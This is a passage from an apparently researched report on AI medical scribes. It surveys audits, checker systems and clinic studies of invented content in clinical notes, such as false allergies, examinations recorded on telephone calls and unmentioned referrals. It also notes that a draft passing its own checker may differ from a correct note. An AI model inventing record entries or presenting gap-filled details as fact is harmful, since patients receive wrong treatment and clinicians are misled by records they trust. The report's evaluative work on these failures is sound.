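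Fox and colleagues attribute the checker's weakness on omissions to the question "Is anything missing?", which gives the model no text to examine. Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A version that used a chain of separate steps caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones, at $0.45 a note. A version that did everything in a single call caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at $0.046 a note.

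Those rates would produce many unnecessary warnings. If one note in ten has an omission, then in 1,000 notes the cheaper version would correctly flag about 37 faulty notes, miss 63, and wrongly flag about 56 others. The cheaper version only gives a low score, so the doctor has to reread the note against the transcript. The more expensive version identifies the missing fact. In one case where it disagreed with a simpler checker, the missing fact was a clindamycin allergy, and a physician who didn't know which checker had produced which result agreed with the more expensive version.

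On 261 notes from commercial scribe products, the false-alarm rates for the two settings rose to 22.4% and 44.2%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the audit could have missed omissions in the notes counted as clean. A hospital would still have to adjust the checker on its own notes before using it.

Scoring a note by how many of the transcript's facts it covers also has a drawback, because the score doesn't fall when the note adds a false fact. The multi-step checker did poorly on added and altered facts, but the single-call version didn't have this problem. Fox and colleagues recommend running a second checker for unsupported statements alongside the multi-step one.

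### Checking while the note is being written

Software can send warnings back to the model instead of showing them to the doctor. Fatehi and colleagues at the health company Optum had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check each draft for unsupported claims, missing facts and material in the wrong section. A draft that failed went back for revision, up to a fixed number of rounds.

| Model writing the notes | Passed on the first draft | Passed after revision |
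|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (up to three rounds in all) | 74.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned (up to five rounds) | 26.8% | 83.2% |

The small model's critical hallucinations fell from 26 to six across the 250 notes. None of the six was in a note that passed, because the checker rejects any note with a critical hallucination. However, these counts come from the same checker that the revisions were meant to satisfy. Only 32.4% of the dataset's reference notes passed, mainly because the rest left out too much. Passing therefore means meeting one strict set of rules, which may differ from being clinically correct.

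The checker doesn't count routine negative findings as fabrications because it treats them as a documentation convention, so it could pass "No known allergies" even if nobody had asked the patient. It would be more likely to flag a false penicillin allergy.

When the small model fixed one section, it sometimes damaged another, for instance by copying the plan into the assessment. Telling it to leave the good sections alone didn't work well enough, so the researchers had the software restore those sections from the previous draft.

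Goyal and colleagues' system for cancer clinics, built at the scribe company DeepScribe, checks facts before writing the note. It extracts facts from the transcript, compares each one with passages of one, two or five sentences, and drops a fact if no passage is similar enough. It also drops facts that resemble the prompt's examples more closely than they resemble the conversation. A separate model then writes the note from the remaining facts and the matching passages.

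On 21 cancer consultations, experts gave the full system 3.17 out of 4 for accuracy, completeness, organisation and writing combined. It scored 3.07 without the check and 2.51 without either the check or the extraction step, while GPT-4o working directly from the transcript scored 3.28. The check's small gain may not come from removing invented facts, since the check also gives the writing model extra context. The 2.51 score is also unfair to the version without extraction, because the writing model had been trained to work from extracted facts but was given a whole transcript. Goyal and colleagues don't report a separate rate of invented facts.

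The similarity test might pass a false entry that the patient has just denied, because "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" are about the same subject in nearly the same words. The threshold has to be low, because a strict one would reject "hypertension" where the patient said "high blood pressure".

Extracting facts without checking them can make notes much worse. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the transcript's facts before writing the notes, major hallucinations rose from four with an ordinary structured prompt to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Presumably every mistake in the list carried over to the writing step, which had less of the conversation available to correct it.

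### Copying the entry from the record

Three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University went further and did not let the model handle one kind of information. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the document that nurses hand over at the end of a shift. The system works from the hospital's records, so it avoids errors from misheard conversations.

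During testing, the model sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record. It may have averaged real readings or made the number up. In either case, a nurse could have mistaken it for a measurement. The developers tightened the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and required a nurse to review every document, but they still judged the remaining risk "clinically unacceptable". The system now displays the measured vital signs directly instead of passing them through the model.

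Several of the published prompts give the model a phrase for missing data, such as "No surgical records available". The prompt for vital signs doesn't, so the study didn't fully test this remedy. The researchers also didn't count errors before or after the change. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, month and shift, but the logs don't record whether the edits corrected mistakes or adjusted the wording.

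Even so, the solution is convincing because software that copies a stored temperature can't generate a new one. It can fail in other ways, such as by opening the wrong patient's record, but developers know how to test for these ordinary software faults.

The audit data from Fox and colleagues suggest how much this could help a scribe. Of the notes they examined, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. The share drops to 24.8% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, and a connected patient record would have supplied the correct ones. The lower figure is a recalculation, and nobody has yet rerun the products with those fields filled in.

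Allergies are harder to copy than temperatures because the conversation can change them. A patient whose record lists penicillin may report a new reaction to latex, or say that a specialist has ruled out the penicillin allergy. The software would need to show the stored entry beside what the patient said and let the doctor reconcile them. If the subject never came up, the field could read "Penicillin (from record, not discussed today)". That wording doesn't imply that anyone confirmed the allergy, though it would still repeat any error in the record.

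### The choice between these remedies and retraining

| Remedy | Main cost | Effect on omissions | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not mentioned" instruction | One line in the prompt | Not measured separately | A visible gap |
| Self-critique | About three times the running time | Not measured for notes | A revised draft, with no sign of what changed |
| Checker that flags notes | $0.05 to $0.45 a note for omissions | Finds 25% to 37% of notes with one | A warning, which may be false |
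| Checker with automatic revision | Repeated checks, which cost more than the writing | Fewer, by the checker's own count | A draft that passed, or none |
| Field copied from the record | A connection to the record | Can miss what the patient said today | The stored entry, ideally with its source |
| Retraining | Training data and computing, paid in advance | Little change, or fewer | A better draft, with its remaining errors unmarked |

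Seethakantha's study used the same kind of check on new summaries and to make training data, so the two uses can be compared directly. Running the check on each new summary cut the errors from 29 to 25, or to 22 with a better detector. Training the model on pairs made from such checks cut them to 15 and added no checking step to later summaries. A developer who can retrain the model should probably do so, and keep a checker for the remaining errors.

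To keep a false penicillin allergy out of the note, copying the allergy field from the patient's record looks better than using a prompt or an automatic checker, provided that the scribe can read the record and the doctor confirms the entry. Copying won't work for today's symptoms or examination findings, because they aren't in the record before the visit and the model has to write them.

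## Audits that count invented facts in finished notes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a count of failures in notes from three commercial AI scribes, based on 565 notes of the same 142 consultations. They verified at least one failure in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The count falls to 140 notes, or 24.8%, if we exclude invented names, sexes and dates, which a connected patient record might have prevented.

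Neither figure is a rate of invented facts, because a "failure" could also be an omission, a wrong dose or text under the wrong heading. Of the 618 failures the researchers verified, 29% were additions, 34% were wrong versions of something in the conversation and 23% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or fitted no category. The researchers don't report how many notes contained at least one invention.

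The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. Composo has no scribe in the comparison, but it has a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that scribes need careful evaluation. The researchers released their prompts, results and software, so others can repeat the count.

### What the scribes had to work with

Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American ones. The researchers wrote the other 40 and planted traps in 30 of them, such as details that scribes tend to mishandle. The notes of the British recordings failed most often, at 43.4%, even though the traps could have inflated the failure rate for the consultations that had them. The rate was 28.3% for the American consultations, 18.3% for the ones with traps and 13.5% for the remaining ten.

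Two of the scribes worked from replayed audio, and 40.4% of one's notes and 42.3% of the other's had a failure. The third worked from the written transcript, which ruled out speech recognition errors, and 21.3% of its notes had a failure. It also produced two notes per consultation, making up half of all the notes, which lowered the overall rate. Fox and colleagues don't rank the products, partly for this reason.

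None of the scribes had access to patient records. When a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A patient who introduced himself as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman". Access to the record might have prevented these errors and others, including some in the medication lists, so the 24.8% can't be assumed to hold for a scribe connected to the record.

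The made-up names show that these products can fill a gap with an invented detail instead of marking it as unknown. The researchers didn't count how often the products did mark a gap, so the errors can't be turned into a rate.

### How the researchers verified an error

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, read every note twelve times. It looked for one kind of error on each of eleven readings and for anything else on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue.

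Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately judged each proposed error against the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject the error if they could defend the note at all. If they disagreed, a third model decided. About one in ten proposed errors survived. The same mistake often turned up in several readings, so the 618 verified findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. The duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure because it is a percentage of notes.

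Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which errors the models had accepted. Fox, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings. A clinician with no other role in the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. This is decent evidence that the models weren't flagging errors that didn't exist, though the samples included only 33 of the 618 findings.

The clinicians also reviewed 13 errors that the models had rated as highly important and then refuted, and judged all 13 genuine. They rejected only one of the 46 items they saw. Either nearly everything in the samples was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Including some deliberately false error reports would have helped to separate these explanations, but the samples contained none.

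The models rejected 1,697 errors that clinicians had rated highly important. If even half of those were genuine, the published count would more than double.

### Allergies, unasked questions and telephone examinations

The largest group of errors concerns allergies and medications, with 111 findings that represent about 47 distinct errors in 33 consultations. Fox and colleagues label the group as omissions, and some notes did leave out an allergy status the patient had given, but the group also includes inventions and wrong doses. Twenty of the findings came from the reading for fabricated content and 18 from the reading for omissions. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another halved the dose of paracetamol.

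The clearest invention in the group is the aspirin allergy that a scribe recorded after an inaudible answer in a chest-pain consultation. The scribe had evidence that an answer was given but not of what it was, unlike a scribe working from a conversation that never covers allergies.

A smaller group of 20 findings, from eight consultations, covers advice the doctor never gave and patient denials about things nobody had asked. In one case the doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the discussion took place at this visit. The true number may be higher than 20, because the models were allowed to dismiss normal documentation conventions and may have dismissed some of these denials on that basis.

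Two products recorded physical examinations in their notes of ten telephone consultations. These examinations account for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors. In one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Nobody labelled which of the other consultations were by telephone, so it is unknown how many calls the products handled correctly.

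The invented findings in these examination notes can contain true information. The patient may well have described the rash accurately, but the notes wrongly record that a clinician saw it. A later doctor would trust an observed rash more than a reported one.

### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues, from the scribe vendor Tortus, published a rate that looks far lower. Fifty doctors helped check 12,999 sentences from 450 notes, and two reviewers read each note. They found unsupported content in 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of these (44%) as major.

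The doctors sorted the 191 sentences by type. Eighty-two were outright fabrications and 56 were wrong negations. Another 33 mixed up details from different parts of the conversation, and 20 asserted a cause that nobody had stated. Fabrications were most common in the plan, the section on next steps.

A doctor signs whole notes, so a rate per note is more useful. The notes averaged 12,999 ÷ 450, or about 29 sentences. If every sentence has the same chance of being wrong, and an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another, then

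share of notes with an invented sentence = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

The number in brackets is the chance that one sentence has no invented facts, and raising it to the power of 29 gives the chance that all 29 sentences have none. At the same rate per sentence, a long note is therefore much more likely than a short one to contain an invented fact.

| Sentences in the note | At least one invented sentence | At least one major invention |
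|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 29 | 35% | 17% |
| 60 | 59% | 32% |

Errors don't occur independently. The experiment in which GPT-4 first listed the transcript's facts produced 54 of the hallucinations in only 25 notes. If each one was a separate sentence, this method, which the researchers then abandoned, accounts for more than a quarter of the total. Calculating that experiment separately from the others lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%. More clustering within the other notes would lower it further.

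So 1.47% of sentences and 31% of notes can describe the same set of drafts. The 31% matches the headline figure from Fox and colleagues only by coincidence, since their 31.3% includes omissions and excludes errors that the models classified as unimportant or defensible. The two studies do share some material, because the 25 consultations that Asgari's team used come from the same collection as the 57 British recordings.

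The estimate also averages 18 experiments, many of which tested different prompts. A vendor would presumably sell a version closer to its best than to the average.

### Two recordings in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers many more products but only two consultations. Ontario's procurement agency sent the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted to sell a scribe to the province's healthcare providers. Medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings, and the auditors later reviewed the professionals' comments.

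Notes from nine of the 20 approved products had invented content. Some included therapy referrals or blood test orders that nobody had mentioned. Others contained statements that the patient had anxiety, or that there were "no masses found", although neither subject came up in the recordings. The latter is particularly worrying because it sounds like an examination result, and a doctor who believed it might see no reason to look for a lump.

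Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. Accuracy was worth only 20 of the 530 points and had no minimum score, so a product could score zero on it and still win approval.

Nine out of 20 is a share of products, not notes. If every product had the same chance of inventing something in each of its two notes, and the notes were independent, that chance would be about 26% per note. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two recordings and the products surely differ.

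The true rate could be higher because the vendors produced their notes offline, not in a live demonstration. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Of the audits discussed here, only this one was done by a public body with no scribe or evaluation tool to sell.

### A comparison with physicians

Physicians' notes also contain unsupported statements. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, compared them with AI-generated notes. The study used recordings of 97 real visits in October 2024 from the scribe company Suki. For each visit, Suki's software wrote one note and a specialist physician wrote another. Two reviewers rated both notes without knowing which was which, and recorded yes or no for whether each contained hallucinated content.

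Reviewers answered yes for 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The reported p-value of 0.01 is consistent with treating all 194 reviews of each type of note as independent. Two reviews of the same note are not independent, so the difference is less certain than it seems.

For each specialty, a single physician wrote all the comparison notes from the recordings and transcripts, without having seen the patients. The 20% is therefore a fair benchmark for the software's task, but it doesn't show how often doctors misreport their own consultations. A doctor who was in the room can also record what they saw, which a reviewer with only the recording might call a hallucination.

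Length may account for part of the gap. Reviewers rated the AI notes as more thorough and much less succinct, and a longer note has more chances for error. If both kinds of note had the same error rate per sentence, the AI notes would have to be about two-thirds longer for length alone to explain the difference between 20% and 31%. Despite the extra hallucinations, reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's in 39%.

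All the authors have a commercial relationship with Suki, which also paid part of the publication fee. This makes the unfavourable result for the AI notes more credible, since the company had no reason to exaggerate it, but not the 20% for physicians, because a high figure for them makes the software look better. The researchers describe the 2024 notes as somewhat outdated.

### Why the rates differ so much

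*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must come from differences between the models, but the audits discussed here also counted different things.

| Audit | What the reviewers counted | Result | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with a verified failure, including omissions | 31.3% | Authors sell evaluation tools |
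| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences with unsupported content | 1.47% | Tortus, a scribe vendor |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Products with invented content in two test notes | 45% | None |
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with hallucinated content | 31% (physicians 20%) | Suki, a scribe vendor |
| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | Unsupported claims within a note | 35.2% or 9.1%, depending on the standard | Augnito, a scribe vendor |

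The standard for accepting an error can greatly change the result, even with the same notes and the same unit. Fox and colleagues tested this on 1,295 of their proposed errors from 115 notes. Claude Opus 5 had already judged these errors under the original instruction, which told it to refute them if possible and listed acceptable defences, including justified clinical inference, normal convention and clinical unimportance.

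The researchers then gave the same model a more lenient instruction, which made it easier to count an error against the scribe. The model had to accept an alleged error if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable. The share of alleged errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Its verdict changed on 902 of them, always from rejection to acceptance.

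The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 with the original instruction found a failure in 54.8% of the same notes. An audit of these notes could therefore accurately report a rate of 28%, 55% or 97%, depending on its method.

The lenient result means that a small difference between two published rates is no reason to prefer one product. A buyer would need both products tested on the same consultations, with the same instructions and the same reviewers. The result doesn't mean that 79% of the alleged errors were real, because they came from a model assigned to find errors and no outside authority settled which ones were correct.

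Using human reviewers doesn't make error counts fully reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. Probably the software was too strict and the clinicians also missed errors. They also cite related work in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly on which of the flagged errors were genuine.

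### Whether a scribe may infer

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a conclusion nobody said aloud counts as invented. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for Augnito, had a language model check notes of 100 consultations, claim by claim. When told to flag anything the speakers hadn't explicitly stated, the model flagged 35.2% of the claims on average. When they told it to accept reasonable clinical inference and made some other changes, it flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

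Some of the flags it dropped were plainly mistakes. The literal checker flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name, Zestril. It also flagged a penicillin-free treatment plan in a note for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The doctor hadn't spelled out that choice, but the usual treatment includes amoxicillin, which could harm this patient. Training a scribe to avoid such flags might make its notes less safe.

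The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came only partly from accepting inference. The revised checker also recognised synonyms, consulted medical reference data and looked for evidence in every section of the note. Of the ten flags it reversed in the worked example, five involved a paraphrase or a drug's brand name, which hardly anyone would call a hallucination. The other five involved inference, and the case for accepting those is weaker.

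One of the five is "Alert, in no acute distress", although nobody in the published transcript mentions the vital signs that should support it. The phrase may be true, since the patient talks normally throughout, but it appears under Objective, where a reader expects the doctor's observations.

Another addition is a suggestion to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persist, which the doctor never proposed. The revised checker accepted it because guidelines recommend it, but the evaluators in Ontario counted referrals and blood tests that were never mentioned as hallucinations.

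The opposite standard also has supporters. The note-writing prompt in *When Reasoning Hurts* instructs the model not to infer, guess, or add normal examination findings. The doctors who worked with Asgari and colleagues counted an unstated cause as a hallucination, even if it was medically plausible. The main argument for this approach is that the doctor is responsible for the reasoning. If the software supplies a diagnosis, a hurried doctor may sign it without having thought of it. Similarly, Australia's regulator classes a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician didn't state, but not if it only transcribes.

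Vachhani and colleagues warn that literal notes may leave out clinical reasoning. They also point out that their revised checker comes close to the human annotators' rate. But as with the penicillin totals, two averages can be similar even when the checker and the annotators disagree about individual cases. The paper doesn't report how often they flagged the same claims.

Its evidence that the revised checker still catches real inventions is also thin. The worked example lists two, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the published note. That note does contain a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but didn't say how much. The comparison of claims doesn't mention this detail.

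Both sides have a point, and whether adding something nobody said counts as an error probably depends on the part of the note. A likely diagnosis under Assessment is useful if the scribe marks it as a suggestion, because the doctor can accept or delete it. But the history and examination record what somebody said or saw, so a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned should count as an error even under Augnito's standard.

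### Topics that nobody mentioned

These audits divide their counts by all notes, sentences, claims or products, which combines consultations in which nobody mentioned a topic with ones in which the patient gave a clear answer about it. None of them measures how often a scribe invents an entry for a topic that never came up, because that would require counting the consultations without any mention of it separately.

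The error rate can differ greatly depending on which notes are counted. Suppose nobody mentioned allergies in 40 of the 142 consultations that Fox and colleagues used. The three products would have written about 160 notes on those 40 consultations. If eight of these notes contained an invented allergy, the rate would be 5% of the notes on consultations that never covered allergies, but only 1.4% of all 565 notes.

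The British and American transcripts are public, so a researcher could work out the real numbers by marking every consultation in which allergies never came up and then checking the allergy entries in the corresponding notes. But Fox and colleagues withheld the notes because the products' terms limit republication, so an outsider would have to run the consultations through the scribes again and might get a newer version of each product.

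## Evidence from clinics: what staff and patients report, and what a false allergy label does

Most of the audited notes came from acted or invented consultations, but in the second half of 2024 a public hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast tried an AI scribe with real outpatients. One hundred clinicians used it in 7,499 consultations over 16 weeks, and 43 of them answered a survey. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of those 43 said they had seen invented content in the drafts.

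The invented facts included drug allergies, medications, tests, weights, blood pressures, smoking status and living arrangements that nobody had discussed. Medical forms commonly have fields for most of these. About 20 clinicians had seen such errors, about four of them frequently.

Sixteen percent of respondents, or about seven people, also noticed what the researchers call bias, a tendency to favour common diseases and their typical symptoms. One wrote that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". One would expect this bias from a model that fills gaps with frequent answers, but so few recollections can't establish the cause.

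### From a share of clinicians to a share of notes

The 47% is a share of the clinicians who replied, so someone who saw one invented blood pressure in 16 weeks counts as much as someone who saw an error every day. The formula that converted Asgari's rate per sentence into a rate per note can still give a rough rate per note here, with notes in place of sentences and clinicians in place of notes. This assumes that every note is equally likely to contain an invention and that clinicians notice every invention.

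The median participant used the scribe twice a week, or about 32 times during the trial. If everyone had read 32 notes, a share of 47% would correspond to an error in 2% of notes. The mean was 75 notes, because a few people used the scribe heavily. If everyone had read 75 notes, the same share would correspond to an error in 0.8% of notes. Clinicians surely miss some inventions, and if they spotted only a quarter of them, the true rates would be about four times as high.

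The 57 clinicians who didn't reply add more uncertainty. Depending on how many of them had seen an invented fact, the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 20% to 77%.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which volunteer physicians graded AI drafts of notes from their own clinics. They found hallucinations in 41 of 356 drafts (11.5%). In nine drafts (2.5%), they judged that the hallucination could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Serious errors of all types included a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who didn't have it and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

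If 11.5% of notes contained an invention, about 98% of clinicians who read 32 notes would have come across at least one. Fewer than half of the Gold Coast respondents remembered any. The Australian product may have made fewer errors, but the clinicians may also have overlooked or forgotten many. The Californian physicians usually graded a draft within hours of the visit, on a form that asked specifically about hallucinations.

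That form defined a hallucination as information that was both undiscussed and inaccurate. A physician who knew a patient had no allergies could therefore leave "no known allergies" unmarked even if allergies were never discussed, so the 11.5% may leave out some invented facts that happened to be true.

### High scores for notes with invented facts

Before the Gold Coast trial, the scribe ran silently in five clinics, and Memon compared 18 of its drafts with the clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. The drafts averaged 37.06 out of 40 for quality, and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.56.

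The total adds up scores for eight qualities, such as thoroughness, organisation and brevity. The drafts led by the most on organisation and thoroughness, and scored lower only on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. A well-organised note with a false penicillin allergy could lose a point or two for accuracy and still get a higher total than a terse, correct one.

Memon scored freedom from hallucination separately from the 40. The 18 drafts averaged 4.83 out of 5, so they lost three points in total, and he must have marked down between one and three of them. This is compatible with the Californian rate, but also with much lower and higher ones.

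In the survey, 88% of respondents thought the scribe produced a good-quality note. At least 35% must therefore have thought this and also seen invented content. Many clinicians evidently still rate the notes as good, since a draft that needs one correction can save a lot of typing.

Memon and colleagues suspect that some inventions came from badly worded instructions that clinicians wrote when customising their note templates. If so, the silent test done before the trial may have missed a source of error that appeared once clinicians began to adapt the product.

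### What the randomised trial recorded

In a two-month trial at UCLA Health, researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that users noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on five-point scales. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

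Random assignment makes the trial good evidence about time saved, but it doesn't help much with accuracy. The ratings are impressions of the drafts, and the control group had no drafts to rate. The ratings can't be converted into errors per note, and they don't show whether physicians without a scribe made fewer errors.

The researchers recorded one mild adverse event over about 15,000 visits in which the two scribes were used. This offers some reassurance about immediate harm, but it is much weaker evidence about harm from false allergy entries, because a false penicillin allergy entered in December may have no effect until the patient needs an antibiotic three years later.

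### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, began its research after people told local branches that AI scribes were putting errors in their records. The resulting report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. In several of the stories, a patient noticed an error that a health professional had missed. One patient, who works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

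People with a bad experience have more reason to send in a story, so the 44 stories can't be used to estimate an error rate. Not all were complaints, and one person thought a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes.

The poll also suggests that patients may often be unable to catch a scribe's errors. Of the 2,795 respondents with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but a patient who doesn't know that software drafted the note has less reason to look for the kinds of error that software makes.

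*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more of the watchdog's cases. One patient's summary included an instruction to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Another patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", leaving the patient with a diagnosis the test had ruled out. The Prozac entry is closer to an invented penicillin allergy, because the conversation contained nothing for the model to misread.

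*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who found that her urologist's letter to her family doctor said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms. She had never taken them. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. A family doctor who accepted that explanation might have stopped looking for the real cause. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a record of illegal drug use would affect her case.

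The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but couldn't establish how the mention of mushrooms had got into it. She thought the error arose in dictation or transcription. The case is good evidence that a false statement can get past a doctor. It is poor evidence that a language model made the statement up, because the error could have been a misheard word.

Medical records contained plenty of errors before AI scribes arrived, so a patient who finds a mistake today can't assume that a scribe made it. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* covers an earlier Healthwatch survey in which patients reported problems ranging from wrong personal details to missing diagnoses.

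### Clinician review as a safeguard

NHS England requires people who use AI scribes to check the notes before adding them to a patient's record. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) recommends timely review of every AI summary.

There is a strong case for having clinicians review the drafts. The clinician was in the room, and can recognise a misheard drug name that an automatic checker would accept because the same wrong word appears in the transcript. Human review has also worked well with an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record* cites evidence that it cut the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures match those of Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), who studied dictated notes that professional transcriptionists corrected before the doctors signed them. A doctor reading an AI draft between appointments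 usually has no transcriptionist to help.

Clinicians correct facts in AI drafts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms and 27% medications. Changes to wording or tone were much less common. Some clinicians deleted symptoms that the conversation did not support.

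But the researchers selected notes that clinicians had edited, so their sample can't show how many errors went uncorrected. The drafts also covered only the history of the illness, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan, with no separate allergy section, so the study provides little evidence on whether clinicians would correct a false entry there.

In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. They may still have read these notes, and many may have needed no changes, since 68% of drafts in a separate sample that physicians graded had no problems. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, which is harder to explain by draft quality. Style and specialty surely explain some of that variation, but it would be surprising if all the physicians checked with equal care.

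One doctor in the Gold Coast trial told interviewers, "I know that busy doctors don't check things". Another found a long passage in a draft and couldn't remember whether the events in it had happened. Such memory lapses are particularly serious when the draft includes a topic nobody mentioned. To catch an invented "no known allergies", the doctor has to remember that a routine question was never asked, possibly after twenty other appointments where it was asked.

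Checking drafts also uses up time that the scribe saves. In the UCLA trial, writing time fell by 41 seconds per note for physicians using Nabla and by 18 seconds for those without a scribe, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds per note. A physician who spent another half-minute checking each draft would have saved no time, though the work might still have been less tiring.

Review has failed even where it was required. Fortune (2025) reported that false diagnoses from an AI tool entered an NHS patient's record, although tools in its category require a clinician to review their output first. Doctors have described similar lapses to Avant, an Australian medical defence organisation. One comment in Avant's *AI scribes in practice* describes a letter that wrongly said a patient had epilepsy because the word "not" was missing. The letter was marked "dictated not sighted", so apparently nobody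 had read it before it was sent.

None of these studies measures the share of invented facts that clinicians catch in ordinary work. If the Davis sample was typical, about 190 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious hallucination. If clinicians caught 90% of these, about 19 would remain in the record, compared with about 95 if they caught half. A researcher could estimate the share caught by planting errors in drafts of simulated consultations and counting how many remain after doctors sign the notes.

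Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that the safety of scribes is still an open question, and that their errors have to be weighed against those of tired, overloaded clinicians. They cite a project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthetic assessments would harm clinical decisions. They also point out that writing a note helps a doctor think. If drafting helps doctors notice gaps, a doctor who only reviews a draft may be less likely to realise that nobody asked about allergies.

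### A false penicillin entry, from the note to the next prescription

Suppose nobody removes the false penicillin allergy from the sore throat patient's note during review. The effect depends first on where the entry goes. Later doctors may never see it if it stays in the text of that note, but if somebody copies it to the coded allergy list, the prescribing software can warn every doctor who tries to give him a penicillin. When he later has a skin infection that a penicillin would treat, he then gets a different drug.

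Penicillin allergy labels are already common, and most are wrong. About 10% of Americans report the allergy, according to the review *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy* (Shenoy, Macy and colleagues, 2019). West, Smith and colleagues (2019) found the allergy recorded for 5.9% of 2.3 million patients in English general practice. The 19.5% in Li and colleagues' test conversations is about twice the American figure.

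About 95% of people who report a penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when doctors test them. Some had a childhood rash caused by a virus, or a side effect such as nausea. Others were once allergic and no longer are, since about 80% of people with the immediate type of allergy lose it within ten years. Reactions are even rarer among patients with a low-risk history. In the PALACE trial, Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2023) gave 187 such patients an oral dose of penicillin without a skin test first, and one had an immune reaction.

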